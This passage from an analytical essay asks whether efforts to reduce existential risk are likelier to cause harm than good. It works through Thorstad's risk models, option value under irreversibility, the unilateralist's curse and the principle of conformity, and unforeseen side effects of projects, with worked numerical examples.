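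Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the best-known pessimists about AI, warned against gambling in his essay "Death with Dignity" (2022). He imagines somebody who admits that their clever scheme almost certainly won't work, but proposes to act as if it will, since otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away the next unpleasant fact for the same reason, and soon they are planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one. For example, three independent assumptions that each have a one-in-five chance of being true have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of all being true.

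He also thinks that such schemes are usually harmful, partly because their inventors have found an excuse to ignore counterarguments and partly because the schemes take resources from more realistic work. Suppose the chance of survival is 10 per cent, and a scheme would add 40 percentage points if its main assumption were true, which has a 5 per cent chance. If the assumption is false, the scheme draws people away from better work and lowers the chance of survival by 3 points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points and the expected loss is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the scheme does harm on average. Its inventor overlooks the loss by treating the 10 per cent chance of survival as zero.

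Yudkowsky instead proposes making whatever realistic improvements are available, to be ready if some unexpected hope appears. He would measure these improvements in log-odds, because a project that doubles a minute chance of survival would otherwise seem worthless. Log-odds are a sensible measure of steady work that others will add to, but a bad way to judge a gamble. Someone who wanted the highest average log-odds would be indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing one unit, whatever the starting chance of survival. Yet that gamble lowers the average chance of survival by 3.6 percentage points if it starts at 90 per cent, and raises it by 3.6 points if it starts at 10 per cent.

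Ladish regards his strategy as identical to Yudkowsky's and objects mainly to the gloomy name. He advises against relying on one unlikely scheme. He says playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for outs, for instance by searching for talented researchers or for policies that would allow more time. The strategy does not justify crazy or violent plans, most of which he thinks are unlikely to work. Such plans would also cause harm that the curve leaves out. The chance of survival cannot fall below zero, but a war started in a failed attempt to prevent extinction would still kill people who might otherwise have had years to live.

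### When the outcome is nearly settled

The calculations so far use a single chance of survival on a single curve. But a 70 per cent chance could also mean that the problem is probably easy and possibly hopeless. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that we live in a world where survival is 99 per cent likely, and a 30 per cent chance that we live in one where it is 1 per cent likely. Overall, survival is 69.6 per cent likely. On a single curve starting from there, one unit of log-odds up would add 16.6 percentage points, and one unit down would subtract 23.9. Averaged across the two possible worlds, the gain is only 0.9 points and the loss 1.4. Help and harm both make much less difference in this case, but the loss is still 1.44 times the gain.

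Rohin Shah, who appeals to the logistic curve in a dispute with Richard Ngo about AI safety research, considers such views rather exotic. They are at least coherent, and they show why a high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself make work on it valuable. Thornley (2026) makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, which discusses the charge that the case for AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the prize is enormous. The value of acting depends on the chance that your action changes the outcome, which can be tiny even when catastrophe is likely. Thornley thinks the chance is large enough in AI, because the field is still fluid and many people can reach the few who make the decisions. If he is right, those people also have a real chance of making things worse.

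Uncertainty about how well the world is run is another reason to think that harm outweighs benefit. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one. The badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world was almost certainly the badly run one, so the future they saved is worth on average only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one.

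The same reasoning applies in reverse to a project that causes a catastrophe. It can only destroy a world that would otherwise have survived, which is more likely to be the well-run one. If the project is equally likely to destroy either kind, the future it destroys is worth 12 per cent on average, more than six times as much as the future that a successful project saves. Forethought chose these numbers for illustration and accepts that the link between high risk and a poor future is debatable. But if the link is real, this is a better argument for the magnitude claim than the ceiling on probability, because it applies to small changes in risk as well as enormous ones.

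## Does irreversibility make harm easier than good?

The arguments about the probability ceiling and the logistic curve concern how far an intervention can move the chance of survival, but another argument concerns how long the results last. Extinction only has to happen once and can't be reversed, whereas prevention has to keep succeeding for as long as there are people to protect. It seems to follow that someone who raises the risk can do permanent damage, while someone who lowers it only protects people until the next danger.

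The premise is true. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity survives *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 37 per cent, and at 20 per cent, the chance of surviving even ten is 11 per cent. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) considers what humanity would need for even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving another billion years. The risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century.

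### Later risk shrinks harms as well as benefits

In an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) worked out what this means for the value of lowering the risk now. He used a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, every century carries the same risk, *r*, and every catastrophe causes extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is only 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999*v* if it is 0.1 per cent.

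Surviving this century secures the value of the century itself, *v*, and the chance of later ones, which together are worth *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent that is 5*v*, so each percentage point of risk removed this century is worth 0.05*v*, and removing all twenty is worth *v*. Removing all of this century's risk is worth *v* at any starting level, because a lower risk leaves less to remove but a longer future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

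Thorstad uses the model to argue that lowering existential risk may be worth far less than its advocates believe. One of his examples is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its present level. On the highest of their three estimates of the threat, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes instead that humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent per century and that the programme lowers risk only in this century. The cost per year of life saved then rises to between $250 and $1,000.

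But later risk reduces the harms by as much as it reduces the benefits. On Thorstad's assumptions, the programme saves between 250 million and a billion expected years of life. A botched programme that raised this century's biological risk by 1 per cent of its present level would lose the same number of expected years.

This doesn't depend on the details of the model. Suppose the future is worth *C* if humanity survives this century and nothing if it doesn't. Raising the risk by one percentage point loses 0.01*C*, and lowering it by one point gains 0.01*C*. A person who causes an extinction replaces a future that goes on, with all its later dangers, with one that stops. A person who prevents an extinction makes the same exchange in the other direction. The first result is permanent and the second may not be, but the distance between the two futures is the same both ways. So permanence alone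 doesn't support the magnitude claim. (Equal effort may still move the risk by unequal amounts, as it does on the logistic curve.)

If the risk will be lower in later centuries, a careful project that reduces it now does more good, and a careless one that raises it does more harm, by the same amount. Many people who think the present risk is high also think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", Carl Sagan's phrase, after which the risk will fall to a low level. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and next, then 0.1 per cent in every later century, a change of one percentage point in this century's risk is worth about 8*v* instead of 0.05*v*. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the figure falls back to 0.05*v*. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon, because new technologies created the present danger and future ones will probably be more powerful.

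### When one effect lasts longer than the other

So far the intervention has changed the risk in one century only. In the final version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every century to come. It is easy to extend his calculation to an action that raises it. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent:

| Change in risk | Lasts one century | Lasts for ever |
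|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 18% | +0.10*v* | +0.56*v* |
| From 20% to 22% | −0.10*v* | −0.45*v* |

A permanent reduction in risk does more good than an equal permanent increase does harm. A lower risk lengthens the future, so more centuries benefit from it, while a higher risk shortens the future, so fewer centuries are left for it to harm. The gap widens with bigger changes. Permanently halving the risk gains 5*v*, but permanently raising it by half loses only 1.7*v*.

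The table supports the pessimist only if we compare a lasting harm with a temporary benefit. Suppose a new institution lowers the risk by two points for a century and then decays, while a new weapon raises it by two points permanently. The weapon does about four and a half times as much harm as the institution does good. People probably mean this when they say prevention must keep succeeding. Institutions need staff, money and public support in every generation, and *High risk, low reward* expresses doubt that any institution founded today will have descendants millions of years from now. Knowledge of how to make a weapon needs much less upkeep.

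Some benefits need little upkeep too. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries could then stop vaccinating against it. The achievement is not completely safe, since two laboratories keep samples of the virus and most people now have no immunity. Smallpox was not an existential risk, but its eradication shows that prevention doesn't always have to be repeated. The argument from permanence therefore needs evidence that harms usually last longer than benefits, which the permanence of extinction doesn't provide.

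### Learning creates a real asymmetry

There is a better argument from irreversibility, which economists developed in the 1970s to think about wilderness. If a government floods a valley and later discovers that the valley was worth more than the dam, it can't get the valley back. If it leaves the valley alone and later discovers that the dam would have been better, it can still build the dam. Only one of the two mistakes can be corrected. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, writing in the same year, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should therefore give some extra weight to the choice that keeps both possibilities open. The extra weight is called option value. (This Fisher is the economist Anthony Fisher, not R. A. Fisher of the geometric model.)

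Suppose an irreversible intervention has an equal chance of being worth +12 or −8. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = +2 on average. If a few years of research would show which kind of intervention it is, and acting after the delay would bring 80 per cent of the benefit, someone who waits can act in the good case, for 9.6, and do nothing in the bad case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8 on average, which is 2.8 more than acting now, so it is the better choice unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 2.8 in some other way.

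If the delay cost nothing at all, waiting would be worth 6, and knowing the answer before deciding would add 4 to the original 2. In symbols, if *B* is the uncertain value of acting, the option value is

E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is what you get by learning *B* and then choosing, and the second is what you get by choosing on the average. The difference is never negative, because somebody who learns the answer can always ignore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that none of this requires a dislike of risk. A decision-maker who cares only about averages should still wait.

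In the example, the harm is smaller than the benefit and no more likely. None of the usual claims that harm is easier than good applies, yet acting now is a mistake. Whether acting now also counts as a harm depends on the counterfactual baseline. If nobody would otherwise have acted, going ahead does 2 units of good on average. If somebody else would have done the research first and then decided sensibly, the baseline is 4.8 units, and going ahead does 2.8 units of harm on average. An impatient person can therefore set back a cause with a project that has positive expected value but is worse than doing the research first.

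The size of the possible benefit also matters less than one might expect. If delay loses 20 per cent of the benefit and the odds are even, acting now beats waiting only if the benefit is more than five times the harm, because waiting gives up only a fifth of the benefit but avoids all of the harm. For a possible harm of 8, the benefit would have to exceed 40. Economists find the same pattern in business. According to *Irreversible Investment* (2008), the return a firm should demand before making an investment it can't recover depends above all on how likely the bad outcomes are.

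The result is best established for all-or-nothing choices such as building the dam. Economists dispute how widely it holds when a decision-maker can choose how much to do, as most funders can. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review several papers that found that it fails in many such cases, but argue that the real exceptions are rare and probably unimportant.

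### What waiting has to achieve

Option value disappears if any of several conditions fails. The table shows how the example changes when one thing is varied at a time. It assumes that a fifth of the intervention's effects, good or bad, come during the period when one could have waited.

| Situation | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the answer, harm is permanent | 2.0 | 4.8 | Wait |
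| Waiting reveals nothing | 2.0 | 1.6 | Act now |
| Once people discover the harm, they can stop it | 5.2 | 4.8 | Act now |
| 60% chance that the opportunity disappears | 2.0 | 1.9 | Act now |

The second row matters a great deal in a field with poor feedback. Waiting is useful only if the research is informative enough, though it needn't be perfect. If the research gave the right answer 65 per cent of the time, whether the intervention was good or bad, waiting would just about match acting now. Anything less accurate would not be worth the delay. In an EA Forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) asks why anyone would delay a decision only to face it later with the same information. He allows one other good reason to wait, that circumstances may become more favourable, but suspects that they more often become less so.

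Waiting sometimes reveals nothing because the information comes only from acting. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for delay can vanish when only an irreversible commitment provides the information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A new inspection regime for laboratories might be similar, since nobody can find out whether scientists will cooperate with it without trying it. The sensible response is often a smaller pilot that is easier to reverse, such as inspections in one country for two years. A pilot helps less with something that spreads by itself, because a small release may become a large one.

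Even where waiting would help, it may help much less than getting the ordinary estimates right. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less to the decision than more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. This is one study of one kind of decision, but it suggests that anyone who appeals to option value should try to estimate how large it is.

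### Delay can be irreversible too

The decision about the dam can be postponed because the valley will still be there next year. Existential risks often differ in this respect. Governments could wait for better climate science before spending money they can't recover, but the planet would keep warming in the meantime. The OECD notes that this warming may also be irreversible, so governments have to compare two permanent losses. In the worked example, a delay that adds a 5 per cent chance of losing 60 units creates an expected loss of 3 units, which is just enough to make acting now the better choice.

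Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm because it removes every option. Anyone who wants to keep humanity's options open has a reason to prevent it, so option value is also one of the better arguments for working on existential risk. Option value is a reason against an intervention only when the intervention would close off more options than inaction would.

Asteroids, unlike faster-moving dangers, seem to offer about as good a case for waiting as there ever is. Ord and others who think that existential risk is high have argued against developing the means to deflect asteroids. As Thorstad explains, they expect miners and armed forces to use the technology, and think it more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Once engineers have developed the technology, nobody can undo that. Waiting, however, adds very little risk. Ord estimates all natural risks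 together at about one in ten thousand over the next century, so a decade's delay forgoes at most about a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe. Astronomers can keep tracking asteroids in the meantime.

The case is much weaker where the danger is growing. If a technology that could cause a catastrophe is ten years away, a field that starts work five years late has lost half its working time. MichaelA makes this point about recruiting people to a problem, and adds that a delay can mean missing the one moment when governments are ready to act. After that, a similar proposal may no longer be possible, however much is spent on it. Still, the chance of losing the opportunity decides the question only if it is quite high, more than 58 per cent in the worked example.

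### What is hard to undo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique, such as a species. For most interventions, the useful question is how much of the effect would remain if the people responsible changed their minds.

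Often, little of an effort's effect would last after the people behind it stopped. Suppose a group persuades politicians to worry about some danger, then decides this was a mistake and stops. MichaelA expects other business to push the issue back down the agenda. If the politicians stay worried, that may be because the danger was becoming obvious anyway, in which case the group's own effect has still faded. Actively reversing the effect is harder, since it may mean going back to the same people and explaining that the earlier advice was wrong. Grants and stockpiles are easier to reverse because they last only as long as somebody pays for them.

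Whether to act now or wait can depend on how reversible the intervention is. In the worked example, acting now is better only if people could later undo at least seven eighths of the harm that was still to come, so a "mostly reversible" intervention may not be reversible enough.

Interventions are hardest to undo when their effects no longer depend on the people who started them. Anyone can copy a dangerous method once it is public, and an engineered organism that breeds in the wild multiplies without human help. Even a defensive military programme can lead a rival to start its own. The rival may keep going after the first country cancels its programme, because by then it has its own laboratories, budgets and suspicions. An agency with a statutory duty acquires staff and supporters who will defend it.

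But these mechanisms don't favour bad effects over good ones. A vaccine recipe is as hard to forget as a pathogen recipe, and an agency that protects people acquires defenders just as a useless one does. People also try to repair harms and preserve benefits, so harms should be shorter-lived where repair is possible. The worrying cases are harms that can't be repaired, and the clearest example is spreading knowledge of a weapon.

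The early choices that 80,000 Hours warns about in young fields can likewise persist, whether they are good or bad. Genetic engineering is an example of a field that started well. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year, scientists replaced the suspension with graded safety precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. Those guidelines led to the local committees that still review such experiments at American universities.

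The biologists gained time to learn, as Arrow and Fisher would have recommended, and started a lasting habit of review. They could do so because few laboratories had the technique then, and nearly all of them complied with the request. When many people can take the irreversible step, one person can't keep the option open by waiting.

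## What happens when any one of many people can act alone?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several people can take a step alone, somebody will take it too often, even if they all mean well. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences against such a virus, but it could also help people make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

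### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose that *N* people can each take some step, and that its value for the common good is *V*\*, whoever takes it. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and each acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*. A person holds back only if the error is below −*V*\*, so all *N* people hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

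1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

The table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

| People who could act | Somebody takes a bad step (*V*\* = −1) | Somebody takes a worse step (*V*\* = −2) | Somebody takes a good step (*V*\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | nearly 100% |
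| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | nearly 100% |

Nobody in the model is selfish, and each person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The average of their estimates would be a better guide than any one of them, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. On average, that is 1.2 above the true value with five people and 2.5 above it with a hundred. As *N* grows, somebody almost certainly takes the bad step, unless there is a limit to how wrong a person can be.

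Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this had already happened in biology. A research team had assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). The rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. But only one journal has to accept a paper, so an editor who rejects it as too dangerous can't be sure of keeping it out of print.

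This does not show that the group does more harm than good. For some of their calculations, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible steps also follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so good and bad steps are equally common and, on average, equally large. On that assumption, a quarter of the steps that a lone decision-maker takes are harmful. The share rises to 40 per cent if five people can act, and approaches one half as more people join. The average result per candidate step falls from +0.28 with one person to +0.21 with five and +0.02 with a hundred. It never becomes negative, because an enormous group can at worst take every step, in which case the good and bad steps cancel out.

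The answer changes if most candidates are bad. If their average value is −1, a lone decision-maker loses 0.02 per candidate, and five people who can each act alone lose 0.22. Poor candidates need strict screening, and a group in which anyone can act screens very loosely. So the curse supports the expectation claim only if there is another reason to think the typical candidate does harm.

The clearest historical harm that Bostrom and colleagues describe is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier there, had a dozen or two sent from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported wild rabbits, but only one person had to do so to cause this damage.

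Settlers had been bringing domestic rabbits to Australia since 1788, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, but these had spread only locally. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), a genetic study, found that numerous earlier introductions had failed to spread, and that Austin's rabbits were probably better adapted because of their wild ancestry. The earlier introductions would have reassured almost anybody, so Austin was not unusually optimistic about the danger. His case shows that one person can irreversibly harm a continent, but it is weak evidence that the person who acts is the one with the most mistaken estimate.

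### The winner's curse

The same problem occurs in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. A sensible bidder considers what the field would be worth if every rival had estimated less, and then offers less than its own estimate.

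A well-meaning person can similarly ask what a step is worth if nobody else who could take it is willing to. Only this case matters, because if somebody else will take the step anyway, your choice makes no difference. Suppose three researchers are each right 75 per cent of the time about whether a paper would do good, and that before anyone reads it, the paper is as likely to be good as bad. If you think it would do good and both of the others think it would do harm, the odds are three to one that they are right.

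Using the same assumption about the values of possible steps, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of a step's value should be before they act. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Four people who each act on any estimate above zero achieve +0.23 per possible step, which is worse than one person would achieve alone. If they use the threshold of 1 instead, they achieve +0.33, which is better than one person alone, and perfect knowledge would bring only +0.40.

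But people find it difficult to make this allowance without talking to each other. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* follows the reasoning further, using a 1998 analysis of juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. If nobody else is willing to publish, the others must think publishing is a bad idea, so you should keep quiet. But if they all reason this way, they will keep quiet whatever they think, and you learn nothing from their silence. You should then trust your own judgement and publish, which starts the argument again.

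People who favour publication can avoid this problem by publishing only some of the time. If fifteen people are each right 75 per cent of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each person who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. Armstrong (2012) proved a general version of this in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. If people have the same aims and the same chances of seeing each piece of evidence but can't communicate, nobody can improve on the best shared strategy by being the only one to depart from it.

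Even the best such strategy leads to many mistakes. In the example with fifteen people, somebody publishes a harmful paper 99 per cent of the time if everyone follows their own opinion, and 43 per cent of the time if they choose at random in the recommended way. The second method also leaves a good paper unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make each of these mistakes only about 2 per cent of the time.

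The evidence on whether people correct for the winner's curse is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists results from experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made offers to a seller. In one version, buyers who ignored what the seller's acceptance revealed would bid too much, and the average bid was 3.78 when the rational bid was about 3. In another version, the same neglect led to bids that were too low, and buyers offered 0.74 rather than about 1. By contrast, research cited in the post on rational unilateralists found that firms in US federal auctions were impressively rational. But those firms bid often and lose money when they are wrong, while a scientist with a dangerous result may face the decision only once in a career.

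### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone who is acting for the common good, and who is one of several people able to act, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse on average. They describe three ways of following it:

- **Collective deliberation.** People share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the obvious remedy, but they may not know who the others are, or may still disagree afterwards. When the evidence is itself dangerous, sharing it may be the very step in dispute.
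- **Meta-rationality.** Each person privately allows for the possibility of being the most optimistic, as a careful bidder does.
- **Moral deference.** People keep their own opinions but let the group, or somebody acting for it, decide. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go.

Even an arbitrary rule about whom to defer to helps. If the tallest person able to take the step decides for everyone, the number of people no longer matters. The next table compares several rules for a group of four, with the same errors as before.

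| Rule | Bad step (*V*\* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (*V*\* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an estimate above 0 acts | 50% | 99.9% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1 acts | 9% | 94% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least three must agree | 1% | 88% |
| All four must agree | 0.1% | 50% |

Voting works very well here, but someone has to decide who votes. A vote among people able to take the step leaves out those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. It also leaves out everyone else the step would affect. Laws have a similar problem because each country's laws apply only within its borders. If each country decides by majority whether to release a new organism, the most optimistic country decides for the world.

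### When anyone can block

The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which any one member of a group can stop a step. The most pessimistic member then decides, so good steps happen too rarely. With four people, a good step fails half the time, exactly as often as a bad one goes ahead when anyone can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. They count blocking as part of the unilateralist's curse, and under their principle, a lone objector should give way more readily. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis 2020) applies the argument to people who try to stop others from speaking or acting.

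If good and bad steps are equally common and equally large, letting anyone act works as badly as letting anyone block, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer action or caution. Which mistake is more common depends on how many people a step needs, and this is a better argument for pessimism than the original model. A ban on a dangerous experiment may need every capable country to agree, while the experiment needs only one willing laboratory. So the risk can rise if just one country wrongly thinks the ban harmful and blocks it, or if just one laboratory wrongly thinks the experiment useful and runs it.

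Not all dangers have this structure, and people can sometimes change it. Armed forces can require two officers to agree before they launch a nuclear weapon. If each officer would wrongly agree 16 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly agree only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Some protective steps also need only one person. A scientist who works out how to make a vaccine can publish the method without asking anybody, and a hundred scientists working on the problem are more likely to find a method than five are.

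### Shared errors and different values

The results also depend on people making independent errors. Suppose instead that half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as a report that everybody has read. With five people and a bad step with a value of −1, the chance that somebody acts falls from 58 to 41 per cent. If the errors are entirely shared, everybody agrees, and the chance is 16 per cent, the same as for one person.

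Shared errors also make majority voting a weaker remedy. A majority of five approves the bad step 3 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 11 per cent of the time when half the variance in those errors is shared. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. The other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. The dissenters are the unilateralists by headcount, but they hold several independent opinions and the majority holds only one. Anyone who defers to a group should therefore ask how many of its members worked out the answer for themselves.

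When people want different things, the step no longer has a single value *V*\*. Suppose it is worth −1 by the average of the group's values, and that people's values vary as widely as their errors. The chance that at least one of five people favours the step then rises from 58 to 75 per cent, so the problem is worse by the group's standards. But the person who acts may have made no mistake, so sharing evidence won't necessarily change their mind, and the analogy with an overpaying bidder no longer gives them a reason to hold back. They might still have a reason to do so if they care about fairness or want others to show the same restraint in return.

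Many real disputes involve differences in both values and estimates of the danger. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help more countries get the bomb, but thought it more important to break the secrecy that let a small security elite control nuclear policy. Better estimates of the danger might not have settled their disagreement with those governments. The curse applies more directly to people who share an aim, as many who work on existential risk do.

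### Has there been too much lone action?

The strongest evidence against conformity is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if people had always followed the principle they propose, the result might not have been good, because mavericks and dissidents started much of what we now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

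They offer several explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. The group whose opinion counts may be wider than the group able to act, so Ellsberg could have considered what the public would want. Past unilateralists may also have been lucky. Or people may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence. The last two explanations lead to different advice. If the mavericks were lucky, we should conform more from now on. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, and people are still too deferential, conforming more would make things worse.

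David Hornbein, who wrote the 2020 LessWrong post, thinks people are still timid. He lists the pressures on anyone who wants to act alone: instinctive conformity, loyalty to friends, lost funding and promotions, lawsuits, prison, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do something. He argues that adding a principle of conformity would just slow progress. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the similar possibility that people already follow the principle without knowing it.

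The table for four people shows what happens if they correct for the curse twice. Suppose fear of disapproval already keeps each of them from acting on an estimate below 1, the best threshold. They then read about the curse and raise the threshold to 2. The chance that a good step goes ahead falls from 94 to 50 per cent, while the chance that a bad step goes ahead falls only from 9 to about half a per cent. If good and bad steps are equally common, the four now do about as badly as if they had never been cautious.

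Hornbein's historical examples are less persuasive than his list of pressures. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, so the model hardly applies to them. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, is closer to an example of one person blocking a disaster. Any historical record of mavericks is also skewed toward success, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that caused human extinction.

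Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already restrain most such cases. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing catch the dangers if the chemist is too optimistic. Countries that disagree about pollution share their estimates during years of negotiation, and Armstrong expects a similar process to prevent a single city from altering the world's climate.

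Armstrong makes three exceptions. Societies prepare badly for tail risks (very unlikely but extremely harmful events) because people forget them between occurrences. Some areas have weak regulation, as in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to stop companies from adding lead to petrol. New technologies often have no rules at all, and a large company can spread one to many people before anyone writes them. In 2016 Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three categories. Most existential risks that people create fall into at least one, so under his reply the curse no longer applies to much of ordinary life but still largely applies to existential risk.

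Hornbein thinks that where particular caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people widely understand the dangers, and altruists who act alone are at most a minor part of the problem. Armstrong's example of a tail risk raises a problem for that view. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them faced objections that a virus might escape or that someone might misuse their methods. They responded with internal reviews, reviews by researchers with similar priorities, and general appeals to the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong considers these reasonable ways to defend an ordinary experiment, but sees no reason to think anyone designed them for a small chance of a very large disaster.

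## Are unforeseen side effects more often bad than good?

People usually start a project because they foresee some benefit. Nobody has checked the effects they don't foresee, so those may be worse. In a 2018 talk to effective altruists, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer distinguished first-order effects, the direct ones that make a project attractive, from less obvious second-order effects. Carl Sagan illustrated the danger with a story from ancient Sicily, retold in Skeptic magazine. The people of Camarina drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had also protected them from their enemies, who then wiped them out.

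### What founders notice

Suppose every candidate project has ten effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. Founders look harder for benefits than for drawbacks, so they notice 80 per cent of the good effects and 40 per cent of the bad ones. In an average project they see four good effects and two bad ones, so it looks worth +2. They miss one good effect and three bad ones, which bring its true value down to zero.

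If founders launch every project in which they see more good effects than bad, the launched projects look worth +3.1 on average but are actually worth +1.1. The founders overestimate the projects' value almost threefold, but the projects still do good on average, because a project with many visible benefits usually has more benefits in total. For the launched projects to do harm on average, the candidates would have to be bad to begin with, for instance because each did a further hidden harm of more than 1.1. That might be true in a field where most changes do damage, but the founders' blind spot is not evidence for it.

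But a project that barely looks worthwhile can do net harm. If founders see three good effects and two bad ones, the project looks worth +1, but the five effects they have missed are worth −0.5 each on average, so it is really worth −1.5. A founder who knew about this bias would launch only projects that looked good by a clear margin. Another reason for a margin is regression to the mean among the best-looking options, which the blogger titotal (2026) calls the optimizer's curse in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*

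Hidden harm can also grow as people pursue a visible goal harder. 80,000 Hours gives the example of British hospitals that faced a penalty for keeping patients waiting more than four hours. Some asked ambulances to drive more slowly, because a longer journey meant a shorter wait at the hospital. Suppose each unit of effort gains 10 on the target, while the damage to everything else equals the square of the effort. Five units produce a net gain of 25, ten produce none, and twelve do net harm. Someone who measures only progress on the target will see no reason to stop at five. This argument supports the suspicion better than the founders' blind spot does, but it applies mainly to people who push a single measure very hard.

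### Side effects that run both ways

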